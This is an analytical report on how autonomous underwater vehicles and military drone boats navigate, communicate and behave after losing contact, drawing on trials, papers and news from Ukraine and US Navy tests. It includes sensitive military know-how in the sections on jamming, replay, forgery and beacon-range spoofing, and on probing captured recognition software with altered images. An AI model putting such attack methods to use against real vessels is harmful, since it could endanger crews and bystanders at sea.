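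off its calculated position in ten hours. This is a moderate current. Omeke, Abubakar and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things*, give a range from centimetres per second in deep water to metres per second in tidal zones.

Fan and colleagues measured the effect of losing the DVL on an AUV during an 80-minute run off China in August 2023. They withheld the DVL readings from the navigation software for the last 21 minutes and compared several substitutes for them. A precise satellite service supplied the true track. The errors below are root-mean-square values, an average that gives extra weight to large errors.

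| Source of speed during the outage | Error east | Error north |
|---|---|---|
| DVL left on, for comparison | 13 m | 8 m |
| Neural network's prediction | 41 m | 28 m |
| Propeller speed | 53 m | 67 m |
| None | 33 km | 26 km |

Even a rough measure of speed greatly reduced the position error. The last row is a poor guide to how good inertial equipment performs, because the listed accelerometer error of 3,000 millionths of gravity would put the position off by about 24 km after 21 minutes. That explains much of the result, but not all of it. The paper's simulation assumed an accelerometer 30 times as accurate, and its errors without any speed measurement were 234 metres east and 322 metres north after a longer outage of 37 minutes.

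The neural network learned the relation between propeller speed, attitude and actual speed from the earlier part of the same voyage, an advantage it might not have on a real mission. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they created the outages artificially and tested only a few routes, and that a fundamental change in the propulsion system would require retraining.

A DVL may also keep running but give wrong readings. When Fan and colleagues added abnormal readings to the data from the voyage, the position estimated by an ordinary Kalman filter was off by 78 metres to the east and 24 metres to the north. A modified filter reduced these errors to 9 and 10 metres. It compares each reading with the predicted value and gives it full weight if the difference is no more than five times the expected noise. Beyond that the weight shrinks, so a reading that is off by ten times the noise gets half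 weight. The filter also keeps updating its estimate of the noise, leaving out suspicious readings so that they don't inflate it. This protects against sudden errors, but a small error that always points the same way would pass, just as a slow false drift in GNSS does.

### Ways to correct the drift

The vehicle eventually needs a position fix from an outside source. Every method of getting one depends on conditions that an adversary or the weather can disrupt, and most methods make the vehicle easier to detect.

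| Method | What it needs | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Surfacing for GNSS | An antenna above the water | The vehicle to radar and cameras, and its receiver to jamming and spoofing |
| Acoustic beacons | Beacons at known positions | The vehicle's own signals, if it has to request a reply |
| Seabed matching | A map and a seabed with distinctive features | The sonar's pulses |
| Coastal landmarks | A camera above the water, visible land and a map | The vehicle at the surface |
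| Sun or stars | A sensor above the water and a clear sky | The vehicle at the surface |

Surfacing for a satellite fix removes all the accumulated error at once, but after a long dive the innovation test, which rejects fixes too far from the vehicle's estimated position, gives little protection against false signals. If the software expects an error of 7.2 km, the test can accept a false position more than 20 km from the estimate. If the software expects an error of only 100 metres because its designers did not allow for the current, the test rejects a genuine fix 7.2 km away. Lampreia, Policarpo and colleagues (2026), in *Celestial Navigation*, find that most research on underwater navigation deals with the absence of satellite signals under water and that deliberate interference when the vehicle surfaces has been largely neglected.

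Acoustic beacons let the vehicle fix its position without surfacing. In a long-baseline system, the vehicle sends a pulse to several beacons on the seabed, each of which replies after a fixed delay. If the reply takes four seconds, excluding that delay, the sound has travelled 6 km and the beacon is 3 km away. A pressure sensor supplies the depth, so ranges to two beacons narrow the position to two points, and a third range identifies the correct one. An ultra-short-baseline system uses a single unit with several receivers close together, which measures the direction of the sound as well as its travel time. Both systems rely on an assumed speed of sound in the water. If the true speed is 1% lower, a range of 3 km is wrong by 30 metres.

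Someone has to place the beacons beforehand, which is practical around a harbour or a pipeline but much less so off an enemy coast. *Optical Coastal GNSS-Denied Navigation for Reduction in AUV Underwater Navigation Error* (Praczyk and Zalewski, 2026) describes seabed matching as an alternative where no beacons exist. A vehicle can follow a known pipeline, or map the seabed as it goes and recognise places it passes again. Over a featureless bottom it has to return to dead reckoning. Lampreia and colleagues also mention navigation by the Earth's magnetic field and by the polarisation of light under water. Neither method requires the vehicle to surface, but the magnetic one needs a map and the optical one works less well in murky water.

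Navigation by the sun and stars is hard to jam. Lampreia and colleagues propose fitting a commercial sun sensor, which costs about €13,000, to an AUV that one person can carry. The sensor is rated accurate to 0.01 degrees, which corresponds to a position error of about 1.1 km, since one degree of the sun's height equals about 111 km on the ground. Star trackers, with accuracies of 0.002 to 0.01 degrees, could in theory do better at night. However, these figures assume an exact vertical reference, which is hard to maintain on a small vehicle in waves. An error of 0.1 degrees in the estimated vertical puts the position off by 11 km. The proposal so far consists of a development plan and computer-aided design models, with no trial at sea.

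### Finding a position from the coastline

The coast is another reference that an adversary cannot switch off. Praczyk and Zalewski, of the Polish Naval Academy, tested whether a surfaced AUV could find its position from camera images of the coast, without photographs of local landmarks or a terrain model. They took 873 photographs at 70 points in the Gulf of Gdańsk, with the camera one metre above the water. From that height the horizon is only about 3.6 km away, so the camera sees only the higher ground and the upper parts of buildings on a more distant coast. The paper does not describe a vehicle taking the pictures, so this tested only the images and the matching software.

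Neural networks divided each picture into sea, sky and land, and marked buildings and forest. The software combined the pictures from each point into a 360-degree view and recorded what was visible in every direction. It then compared the result with what a map predicted for the true position and up to 36 others on a circle around it. The researchers left out positions that fell on land and repeated the test with circles of different sizes.

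When the software matched only the directions of buildings and forests, it picked the true position in just 45% of cases, even with the other candidate positions 8 km away. Similar groups of buildings appear along much of the coast, so without distances the software often matched a town in the picture with the wrong town on the map.

A method that estimated distance did much better. Closer land usually looks taller, so the researchers used 86 other photographs from the same gulf to relate the land's height in pixels to its distance. The results depended strongly on how far away the wrong candidates were.

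| Distance to the wrong candidates | True position chosen |
|---|---|
| 8 km | 86% |
| 4 km | 83% |
| 3.2 km | 64% |
| 2.4 km | 55% |
| 1.6 km | 41% |

Combining both methods raised the first two figures to 90% and 86%. One of the worst errors occurred where the land appeared about 30 pixels high. Land that appears that high in this gulf is usually about 5 km away, but this stretch of coast was 10 km away.

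The test was easier than real use because the true position was always among the candidates. A real vehicle would have to choose from a grid of points, none of which is exactly right. The software was also trained to estimate distances using pictures of the same coast, and it would need new pictures for a mountainous one. Praczyk and Zalewski consider the method adequate only away from land. It could help a vehicle that a current has carried 7 km from its estimated position, but the fix is so coarse that it would probably make the estimate worse for a vehicle only 100 metres off.

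### Why messages under water are slow and often lost

Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres per second, roughly 200,000 times slower than radio through air. A message takes two seconds to reach a vehicle 3 km away and the reply takes another two, plus the time needed to send the data. An operator therefore cannot steer the vehicle around an obstacle. In the Italian trial, a message took about 1.5 seconds to cover 960 metres, although the sound itself needed only 0.64 seconds.

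The data rate is a tighter limit. *Security of Underwater and Air-Water Wireless Communication* (Aman, Al-Kuwari and colleagues, 2022) gives rates for acoustic links of 1.5 to 50 kilobits per second over half a kilometre and 0.6 to 3 kilobits per second over 28 to 120 km. At those rates, a compressed sonar or camera image of 100 kilobytes (800,000 bits) takes between 16 seconds and nine minutes to send over half a kilometre, and between four and 22 minutes over the longer distances, if no data is lost.

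Real networks can be much slower. In the Italian trial, a vehicle sent 100 messages of 64 bytes in about eight and a half minutes, or 100 bits per second, partly because three stations took turns to transmit. At that rate, the image would take 2.2 hours to send. If only 15% of the messages arrived and the sender repeated each one until it got through, sending the image would take about 15 hours. A vehicle on a mission therefore has to send a short description, such as an object's type and position, and store the image until someone recovers the vehicle. Light can carry data fast enough for images, at about a megabit per second over 25 metres, but murky water can cut its range to a few metres.

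Sound also reaches the receiver by several paths, because it reflects off the surface and the seabed. Omeke and colleagues report that in shallow water the echoes can last more than 100 milliseconds. At 3 kilobits per second, an echo that long overlaps the next 300 bits. Receivers can correct for a known pattern of echoes, but the pattern changes as the vehicles move and the surface rises and falls. Motion also shifts the pitch of the signal far more than it would shift the frequency of a radio signal, because sound travels much more slowly than radio waves.

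Temperature, salinity and pressure change the speed of sound with depth, so sound travels along curved paths. Two vehicles can therefore be close together while one is in an acoustic shadow. Sound also tends to stay near the depth at which it travels slowest. Cosimo and colleagues tried to use this with two AUVs, a leader and a follower, in the Gulf of La Spezia on 19 November 2025. The leader measured the speed of sound down to 40 metres, found the depth where it was lowest and sent the follower a command to go there. Since the follower might have been in a shadow, the leader rose towards the surface and repeated the command every five seconds on its way back down. The follower sent 100 messages before changing depth and 100 afterwards.

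| Initial distance | Received before | Received after |
|---|---|---|
| 120 m | 98 | 59 |
| 265 m | 78 | 35 |
| 960 m | 9 | 15 |
| 1,030 m | 15 | 17 |

Cosimo and colleagues conclude that the change of depth brought measurable gains at about a kilometre and made a negligible difference closer in. The numbers don't support this well, because gains of two and six in bursts of 100 messages could easily be chance, while the losses at the two shorter distances are large. According to a note to the results, the first trial crashed and produced no data, yet the paper gives figures for it. The distances are also uncertain, since the researchers knew each vehicle's position only when it dived, and currents may have moved the vehicles afterwards. The trial is better evidence that the software works on real vehicles, and that reception can change drastically within one test for reasons that are hard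 to separate.

### Jamming, replay and forgery

Aman and colleagues list jamming, eavesdropping and impersonation among the attacks on underwater networks and note that researchers have already demonstrated weaknesses in such systems. The Italian trial included no adversary, so it shows the conditions in which an attack would occur but not how well one would work. The figures that follow are calculated from the physics of sound and the trial's message sizes and timing.

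Distance protects an acoustic link from jamming better than it protects GNSS, because the genuine sender may be only a kilometre away and seawater absorbs high-frequency sound quickly. By the formula in Aman et al., seawater absorbs more than three quarters of a signal's power in every kilometre at 26 kHz, the middle of the band used in the Italian trial. If the vehicle's partner is 1 km away and the jammer is 5 km away, the jammer needs about 10,000 times as much power to sound as loud at the receiver. At 1 kHz, where seawater absorbs very little, it needs only about 27 times as much. Long-range links have to use low frequencies, so they are easier to jam from far away.

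Jamming is also difficult to recognise, because ships, breaking waves and snapping shrimp all make noise. In the tests in Italy, most messages sent over a kilometre were lost even though nobody was jamming them. Software that raised an alarm whenever 85% of messages were lost would have given a false alarm in both of the longer-range tests. Repeating lost messages also uses energy, because an acoustic modem draws 10 to 100 watts while it transmits. A jammer can therefore shorten a mission even if some messages still get through.

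In a replay attack, the attacker records a genuine message and sends it again later, without needing to understand it. In a team organised like the one at La Spezia, an order to change depth, replayed hours later, could move a vehicle to a depth where it can no longer receive its partner's signals. An attacker could also misdirect a vehicle with a forged message, such as a false target position or an order to surface.

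An attacker can mislead a vehicle less noticeably by altering the signals from its beacons. If a beacon's reply arrives a tenth of a second late, the beacon seems 75 metres farther away, because the vehicle halves the round-trip time. If the beacon broadcasts at fixed times and the vehicle only listens, the same delay adds 150 metres. When there are more beacons than the calculation requires, one false range usually contradicts the others, and the software can discard it. But an attacker who alters all the ranges consistently can move the calculated position without causing a contradiction. A gradual change would also look much like drift in the inertial system or an error in the assumed speed of sound.

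### How a vehicle can check who sent a message

The standard defence against forgery is a message authentication code, a short string that the sender calculates from the message and a secret key. The receiver repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and ignores the message if the result differs. A common code length is 16 bytes, which makes a 64-byte message a quarter longer. The extra data hardly matters on a radio link, but under water it takes more time and energy to send and gives an eavesdropper more to hear.

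The slow channel does help the defender in one way, by limiting how many guesses an attacker can make. A four-byte code has about 4.3 billion possible values, so trying them all at one guess every five seconds would take nearly 700 years. Trying every two-byte code would take less than four days, so designers cannot shorten the code much further.

An attacker can record a message and replay it, because the recording includes the valid code. Numbering the messages prevents some replays, since the receiver can reject any number that is not higher than the last. But if the attacker also blocks the original message, the receiver may accept the recording later because its number is still unused. A time stamp limits how long the recording remains usable, though the receiver has to allow at least several seconds because sound travels slowly and messages may need to be resent. As with Galileo's codes,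 a delayed copy of a beacon's genuine reply also passes the check, so it can still give a false range.

In contested waters, sharing one key across a team of vehicles is risky because anyone who captures a vehicle and extracts the key can forge messages to all the others. Giving each pair of vehicles its own key limits the damage, but a broadcast can then no longer carry a single short code that every vehicle can check.

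A receiver can also use the way sound arrives to check who sent a message. Sound from a given place has a particular pattern of echoes, delay and direction, and a message from elsewhere should have a different one. The receiver can compare each message with earlier ones from the same sender, without a secret key or any extra data. But the genuine sender's pattern also changes. At La Spezia, reception over a nominal 120 metres fell from 98 messages to 59 after the vehicles changed depth. A strict check might reject a genuine sender that has moved, but loosening it might mean accepting messages from an attacker nearby. The method is therefore better suited to supplementing cryptography than replacing it.

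### Staying in contact or staying hidden

Every acoustic message also reveals the vehicle's presence to anyone within earshot. Encryption hides the content but not the sound. A vehicle can lower its power, spread the signal over a wider band or make it resemble natural noise, but each of these also makes the message harder for the intended recipient to receive. The studies that measure this trade-off for teams of AUVs are simulations in which the eavesdropper only listens.

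Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Optimization of Cooperation Efficiency and Communication Covertness for Target Detection*, simulated six AUVs that explored a volume of water 200 metres square and 100 metres deep under the direction of another AUV. A fixed eavesdropper had to decide whether it was receiving noise alone or noise plus a signal. It could raise a false alarm or miss a transmission, and for someone who guesses at random the rates of these two errors add up to 1. The study limits the statistical difference between the two cases in such a way that, in each two-second step,

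false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − ε.

A smaller ε means better concealment. The vehicles learned by trial and error how to move and how loudly to transmit within this limit. The team's efficiency, which rises with the area explored and falls with the time taken, was about 0.0085 with a loose limit. It was still 0.0075 at ε = 0.05, but it dropped to 0.0034 at 0.02 and approached zero with a still stricter limit, because the permitted power was too low for orders and reports to arrive reliably.

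These values may not carry over to a real link, because the simulation assumes a bandwidth of 10 MHz around a frequency of 30 kHz, whereas Omeke and colleagues put the whole usable range for sound at 1 to 100 kHz. A real link would carry far less data, so the collapse might come at a looser limit. The protection also applies only to single steps, and an eavesdropper can listen for longer. If the steps are independent, the guaranteed minimum for the sum of the error rates at ε = 0.05 falls from 0.95 after one transmission to 0.5 after 100 and zero after 400. In practice, a team would also rarely know where the eavesdropper is.

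A vehicle can also reduce its exposure by sending fewer, better-chosen messages. In *Task-Oriented Sensing and Covert Transmissions for Collaborative Multi-AUV Systems*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) simulated four AUVs pursuing a moving target across a square kilometre. To stay quiet, the vehicles used passive sonar, which measures the direction of a sound but not its distance. They needed to communicate to combine bearings from different places, because a single bearing is not enough to locate the target.

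The vehicles that never transmitted did worst. Those that transmitted at every step did better, but their messages interfered with one another. The best practical results came from vehicles that learned when a message was worth sending and how loud it had to be. They transmitted more when the target's position was uncertain and less once they had found it. Their efficiency, the capture rate divided by the number of steps, was about 20% higher than that of vehicles using IC3Net, an earlier method that learns when to transmit but always uses the same power. The study leaves impersonation and false messages to future work, but a team that sends few messages has fewer chances to notice a false one.

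Another option is to move the receivers closer to the submersible. The Maritime Executive describes how the British project with small sailing boats will test this with the submersible XV Excalibur. A 12-metre autonomous boat, the Oceanus12, will carry the sailing boats, called C-Stars, to the area and launch them. The C-Stars only receive sound, so they do not reveal themselves acoustically. The submersible still has to transmit, but it can do so more quietly or less often with a C-Star nearby.

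Going by the Italian figures, 78% of messages arrived at 265 metres before the change of depth, so sending a message twice would give a 95% chance that at least one copy gets through. At about a kilometre, where 15% arrived, it would take 19 copies for the same chance. These estimates assume that each copy's chance of arriving is independent of the others, which is optimistic if the vehicle is in an acoustic shadow. A dense group of boats could also reveal roughly where the submersible is, especially if the boats report what they hear by radio.

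The Maritime Executive describes the project's plans but no results. Matthew Ratsey, managing director of ZeroUSV, which makes the Oceanus12, says the boats can "listen passively and provide assurance without compromising the mission". That assurance is for the people ashore, because if the boats only listen, the submersible has to continue without knowing whether anyone received its message.

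## What happens when a vehicle loses contact with its operators?

A submerged vehicle is out of contact for most of its mission, and its designers plan for that. Surface vessels can use radio the whole time, so navies have come to rely on live video and remote steering. In August 2025 a satellite network failed while the US Navy was testing about two dozen uncrewed boats off California, and the test stopped for almost an hour.

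### What the links carry

A boat near its operators can use a direct radio link, which works about as far as the horizon. For antennas *h₁* and *h₂* metres above the water, the limit in kilometres is roughly

4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂).

Two radio antennas 2.5 metres above the water can stay in contact up to about 13 km apart. A satellite link reaches much farther, but its delay depends on the orbit. According to the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defence research centre, the satellite terminal on a Russian cargo boat called Briz can have a delay of 800 milliseconds because it uses satellites in a very high orbit. An attack boat at 40 knots travels 16 metres in that time. Starlink's satellites orbit much lower, so the delay is short enough for operators to steer by video.

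Steering commands must arrive quickly but need little bandwidth. A 100-byte command sent ten times a second uses 8 kilobits per second. Usable video may need 2 megabits per second, or 250 times as much. Permission to attack can be a single short message, but the boat has to check who sent it and whether it still applies. Software updates are large and can usually wait until the boat is in harbour. Sending them by radio lets a navy repair a fault at sea, but it also lets an attacker who can forge an update take control of everything on board.

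When a radio link weakens, high data rates fail first, so an operator may lose the video feed while still being able to steer. Saglam, O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Communications Equipment Performance for Reliable USV Teleoperation and Autonomy*, tested a common military radio between the shore at Norfolk, Virginia, and a vessel that stopped at 14 distances up to 7 miles away. At up to 100 kilobytes per second, enough for commands and status reports, the link lost about 0.002% of the data at any distance. At 500 kilobytes per second, losses reached almost 4.7% at 7 miles, when a cargo ship briefly blocked the line of sight. The researchers also had trouble measuring the link's maximum speed at that distance because the test hung for over a minute or the connection dropped completely. The sea was calm and nobody was jamming the radio, so a real patrol could expect worse performance.

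The control station usually sends the boat a short "heartbeat" message at regular intervals, and the boat treats the link as lost if none arrives within a set time. Suppose the station sends one every second and 5% go missing at random. If the boat reacts after three misses in a row, it will raise a false alarm about every 2.3 hours. If it waits for ten, false alarms will almost never happen, but at 20 knots it will travel about 100 metres before it reacts. Losses are often not random, however, because a passing ship can block many heartbeats in a row. Saglam and colleagues found that designers mostly set the time limit by rule of thumb.

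### Causes that look alike from the boat

The heartbeats stop in the same way whatever the cause, but the cause determines which backup will work.

| Cause | What goes wrong | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | A transmitter drowns the signal at one end of the link | Another frequency, a directional antenna, or leaving the area |
| Provider outage | The satellite network fails for all its customers | A link that doesn't use that network |
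| Overload | The vehicles together need more capacity than the link has | Poorer video, with priority for commands |
| Withdrawn access | The provider or a government blocks certain terminals, areas or speeds | A provider that answers to someone else |
| Loss of the controlling ship | The operators and their equipment are gone | Another ship or a shore station that is ready to take over |

The US Navy experienced both an overloaded Starlink connection and a Starlink outage in 2025. *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters report carried by MarineLink, is based on internal Navy documents about the trials and a source familiar with them. In April the Navy tested uncrewed boats and flying drones together in California. Controlling them all took so much data that the Starlink connection became unreliable. A Navy safety report said that "Starlink reliance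 exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load", but it also identified problems with radios from Silvus and a network system from Viasat. Reuters doesn't give the number of vehicles or the data rates, so it is hard to tell how many boats the link could have supported.

The August failure was a worldwide Starlink outage that affected millions of users. It left the two dozen boats "bobbing off the California coast", in Reuters' words, which suggests that they stopped, though perhaps not because they were designed to. During other Navy tests in the preceding weeks, connections had dropped intermittently with no clear cause. Reuters did not attribute either the April or the August failure to an enemy attack. The Navy and SpaceX did not respond to its questions.

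To stay in contact during the August outage, each boat would have needed a link to a separate network, because a second Starlink terminal would have failed too. That link would have required another antenna, more power and a second contract. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told Reuters that Starlink's wide coverage justifies accepting the vulnerability. His position is easier to defend for a test range than for a strait, where a boat left without control for an hour may end up in front of a tanker.

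### Jamming and drifting boats in the Black Sea

Ukraine's attack boats have relied on Starlink throughout the war, and most public evidence on how an enemy disrupts such links comes from their operations. One of the warring sides supplied nearly all of that evidence.

Russian jamming is heaviest around fixed targets. Clark (2024) reported in *Sea Drones in the Russia-Ukraine War Inspire New Tactics* that Russia was jamming both GPS and Starlink around the Kerch Strait, where a bridge connects Crimea with Russia. The Snake Island Institute describes satellite navigation jammers near naval bases and sudden losses of Starlink coverage during raids on Sevastopol. Jamming suits the defence of a bridge or base because the defender can install the jammers beforehand and the boats have to come to them. The commander of Group 13, the Ukrainian intelligence unit that operates the Maguras, acknowledged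 in Ukrainska Pravda's *The war at sea rages on* that Russia protects its facilities this way. He said his unit studies each facility and equips the boats accordingly.

According to the Snake Island Institute, Ukraine added high-frequency radio and, near the coast, mobile phone connections as backups. Some boats also had a "blind strike" mode, in which inertial navigation steers them towards the last known target after all outside signals fail. If the signals fail 10 km from the target, a boat travelling at 40 knots needs about eight minutes to reach it. An inertial unit that drifts by a nautical mile per hour would by then be off by about 250 metres on average. The boat could still hit a long bridge with that error, but it would probably miss a moored ship unless a camera guided it at the end.

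The institute says that jamming rarely defeated a whole wave of boats and sometimes disrupted Russia's own communications. However, the institute worked closely with the Ukrainian units and does not count the boats that jamming stopped. By contrast, two naval officers from a coalition that supports Ukraine said at a 2026 conference that the success rate of the boat attacks had plummeted because of new Russian countermeasures, according to The Maritime Executive's *Russia is Fitting its Drone Boats With Illicit Starlink Terminals* (2026). They did not say how much of the decline was due to jamming.

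Even the people involved may not know why a link failed. In a 2022 raid, several Ukrainian boats failed when they lost Starlink. The Snake Island Institute suggests that either Russia jammed the signal or SpaceX blocked service in the area. It cites a Reuters investigation into Starlink's shutdown while Ukrainian troops were retaking territory, which is weak evidence about why the boats lost their connection.

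Boats that lose control can also end up in neutral countries. In June 2026 the Ukrainian Navy said that one of its boats had ended up off Romania after Russian electronic warfare caused it to lose control. *Ukraine claims drone ended up near Romanian coast after Russian jamming* (Butun, 2026) also reports that Russia denied all responsibility. Romanian media reported that a sea drone had exploded in the port of Constanța while officials were inspecting it. In May, fishermen in Greece had found a Magura in a coastal cave with its engine running and towed it into port, according to *В Болгарии нашли беспилотники на морском побережье* (2026), from the Russian outlet Profile.ru. The article does not say how the boat reached the cave.

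### Russia's search for a link of its own

Russia has had more trouble than Ukraine finding a link for its boats. The Snake Island Institute puts the range of Russia's radio-controlled Katran at 100 to 200 km. Another Russian boat, the Ushkuynik, is controlled through a fibre-optic cable that unrolls behind it and can't be affected by radio jammers. But analysts estimate the boat's range at no more than 100 km, and the cable can snag or break.

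Starlink would solve the range problem. In February 2026 SpaceX limited service in Ukraine to a "white list" of terminals, which disconnected the unregistered ones that Russian troops were using, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine eliminates Russian unmanned boats powered by Starlink, official says* (2026). Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, claimed in May that this had wrecked Russian plans to use attack boats in large numbers that year. He said Russia no longer had access to Starlink and its other links either did not work or were too unreliable, according to UNIAN's *РФ готувала контрнаступ у морі на 2026 рік* (2026).

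A month later, Beskrestnov reported that the Russian boats Ukraine had just destroyed off its southwestern coast carried Starlink terminals. If both claims are true, Russia found a way around the block within months. The Maritime Executive describes one possible way, paying Ukrainian civilians to register terminals on Russia's behalf. Mediafax's *Ucraina anunță că a distrus drone rusești conectate la Starlink* (2026) noted that Russia had not commented. Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian official, is the source of the claims about both the failed plans and the terminals on the boats, and no outside inspection of the boats is public.

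### When access depends on another government

Ukraine's forces also had problems with access to Starshield, a military version of Starlink that the US Department of Defense manages. On the night of 13–14 October 2026, terminals on fast-moving drones began to lose their connection without warning. *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026), from the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi, reported cut-offs at speeds from 72 to 161 km/h. The next day, Ukraine's defence ministry said that terminals were working again at up to 160 km/h.

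Sources disagree about the cause. Reuters reported, citing two American officials and one Western official, that the White House had told the Pentagon to limit Ukraine's use of Starshield. A summary of that report, h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026), adds that a senior US official denied that President Trump had made the request. The White House called the disruption a "technical malfunction". A spaceflight analyst quoted in The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026) said the decision came from the American customer, not SpaceX. Elon Musk denied responsibility for the limits, according to The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine’s drone warfare vulnerability* (2026).

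Ukraine's defence ministry said on 24 October that the systems worked at over 400 km/h again, but the limits returned in November. UNN's *Starshield restrictions in Ukraine continue* (2026) quotes a Ukrainian diplomat as saying that the limits had been in force for five days and that their cause was unknown. By late November they applied only in Russian-occupied areas, according to a Ukrainian military official cited in Fakti.bg's *Starshield restrictions lead to Ukrainian drone losses*.

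All the reported losses were of aircraft, but the lowest speed cut-offs would have affected boats as well. Three Ukrainian units told a charity official that they regularly lost their connection at 75 km/h, and the Magura's top speed is more than 42 knots (about 78 km/h). A Magura could therefore have cruised normally at 22 knots and then lost its video in the final sprint. A limit of 160 km/h wouldn't affect any boat of this kind. It is unclear from the reports whether the restricted area includes the waters around Crimea.

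The withdrawal of a communications service is hard to prepare for because the boat's equipment still works and its owner cannot restore the connection. A navy cannot test for this the way it tests a boat against jamming, because the risk depends on whether an ally will still provide the service next year. The United States is less exposed to that risk than Ukraine, though it still depends on one company.

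### When the controlling ship is lost

A crewed ship can control several boats over local radio, without a satellite. If the ship sinks or has to switch off its transmitters to hide, all of its boats lose their operators at once. An enemy who can't find the small boats may attack the ship instead. Shephard raised this problem in October 2026, after an American carrier group deployed with an uncrewed surface vessel. A week before the deployment was announced, the US Navy's top officer, Admiral Daryl Caudle, had warned that Ukraine's success with uncrewed systems would be hard to repeat across 5,000 nautical miles of the Pacific. No shore station there is within radio range, and a replacement ship may be days away.

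Another ship can take over only if it has a working link, the right keys and recent information about what each boat was doing. The boats also need a rule about whose orders count, in case the original ship was only out of contact and starts transmitting again. Otherwise, two crews that each believe they are in control could send the same boat in different directions. Giving many ships the keys in advance makes a handover easier, but an enemy who captures any one of those ships can then command the boats. There is very little public evidence on how well such handovers work in combat.

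### A patrol near a busy strait

Lost-link behaviour is what a vehicle does on its own after losing contact. Suppose a small surveillance boat is patrolling 3 km from a shipping lane, with a hostile coast nearby and its base 60 nautical miles away. A jammer cuts its satellite link and GNSS reception, and a current of 1 metre per second runs towards the lane. No public trial compares responses in this situation, so the risks below are judgements based on the example.

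| Response | Collision | Capture | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | High, because it drifts into the lane | High | Low at first, higher if it drifts into foreign waters |
| Return to base | Moderate, if its position is uncertain | Lower once it leaves the area | Low on a route that avoids foreign waters |
| Wait in place | Low while it knows its position | High, because it is easy to find | Low |
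| Continue the patrol | Low if it detects and avoids ships | Moderate | High if its orders are out of date |
| Disable itself | High if it floats, lower if it sinks in deep water | Low if it sinks or erases its data | High if it uses explosives |

A boat that stops its engine drifts into the lane in 50 minutes, less time than the August outage lasted. A boat that waits uses its engine to stay in one area. *A Deeper Dive Into Behaviors*, an MIT lecture (Benjamin, 2026), lists a full stop, station-keeping and loitering as separate software behaviours. To wait, the boat must know its position. If the adversary spoofs GNSS instead of jamming it, a boat that tries to stay in one place will move in response to the false positions.

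Returning takes the boat away from the jammer, so contact may come back on the way. At 10 knots the trip takes six hours, and an inertial unit that drifts by a nautical mile per hour could be six miles off by the end. Radar matching could correct this near a distinctive coast. The US Navy has tested another remedy in the Red Sea, where small boats carried equipment that finds their position while GPS is jammed. The commander of the test unit described the equipment to Military Times, but the Navy hasn't disclosed how it works. Returning also lets an adversary end a patrol by switching on a jammer, and the adversary may be able to follow the boat home.

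A boat that continues after losing contact can still complete its mission, and it is harder to seize while it is moving. But circumstances may have changed, and the boat won't receive an order to return if, for example, there is a ceasefire. Sinking the boat or erasing its software protects its secrets but can't be undone, and the link may come back an hour later. If the boat blows itself up near a tanker, the tanker's crew will reasonably assume that someone is attacking them.

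Small drone aircraft have standard procedures for losing contact, but not all of them suit boats. DeltaQuad's *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*, an aircraft manual, says that by default the aircraft returns after 60 seconds without a link. Under the procedures of DroneUp, a drone delivery company, the aircraft lands immediately if it loses both the link and GPS. A boat can't land to get out of traffic, and if it stops, it remains in the way of ships. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology* notes that differences between makers' procedures make drone aircraft less predictable for air traffic control. A tanker's crew has the same difficulty predicting whether a boat that has lost contact will stop, turn round or carry on.

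Underwater vehicles routinely lose their acoustic links. A guide by Melon Robotics compares two responses, surfacing at once and hovering for a set time. Surfacing helps the owner find the vehicle, but the vehicle is then no longer hidden and may come up among ships.

In this example, a sequence of responses is probably safer than any single one. The boat could move away from the lane immediately, wait several minutes, and then go home by a route chosen before the mission. It would erase its data only if someone boarded it. But each extra step adds cases for engineers to test, especially where the boat has lost its link and also can't determine its position.

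### What a captor gains

States have seized uncrewed vehicles several times without firing a shot. In December 2016 a Chinese naval ship took an American underwater glider off the Philippines and gave it back five days later. In September 2022 an Iranian warship picked up two American Saildrones in the Red Sea and released them the next day. Iran said it had captured a Dive-LD in September 2026. The commander of the US test unit in the Middle East said in early 2025 that attempts to steal the Navy's boats had increased after October 2023, but that his unit had kept all of them.

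A captor can learn something from a vehicle's exterior alone. In August 2026 a Romanian F-16 fired on an unidentified black boat drifting near a Romanian gas platform, and a disposal team destroyed it. The naval analyst H. I. Sutton identified a navigation radar, a camera, a local radio antenna and two flat panels that may have been satellite antennas from images of the boat. According to Digi24's *Drona maritimă de lângă Neptun Deep*, he thought the boat was probably Russian, though of a type he had not seen before.

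If a boat is captured intact, its memory may contain the route, recorded images, radio settings and the secret keys that authenticate messages. A registered satellite terminal might keep working until someone reports it missing. The captor can also copy the software that recognises ships and test it on thousands of altered images to find ones it misidentifies. Other boats with the same software would then be vulnerable to the same images, even if their owner had changed every key.

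Encrypting the memory limits the damage at modest cost. Automatic erasure is riskier, depending on what triggers it. If the Navy's boats had erased their software whenever they lost contact for half an hour, the August outage would have disabled all two dozen. Explosives protect the equipment from inspection, but they endanger anyone who finds the boat, including fishermen and port officials in neutral countries.

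### Decisions to leave on board

More autonomy clearly helps with tasks where delay is dangerous and the right action doesn't depend on new political or military information. When the link is lost, a boat that can avoid a ferry, correct its position by radar and find its way home is safer than one that can only stop. It also sends less data, which reduces the risk of overload when many boats operate together. These abilities depend on sensors that can also fail, but without them a boat that loses contact in a busy strait is uncontrolled.

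The use of force is different because permission to attack goes out of date. If operators approved an attack on a ship moving at 15 knots and then lost contact with the boat for an hour, the ship could be anywhere in an area of about 700 square nautical miles. The boat would have to find the ship again and distinguish it from everything else there. It would also have no way to determine that the ship had surrendered or that a neutral vessel was now alongside.

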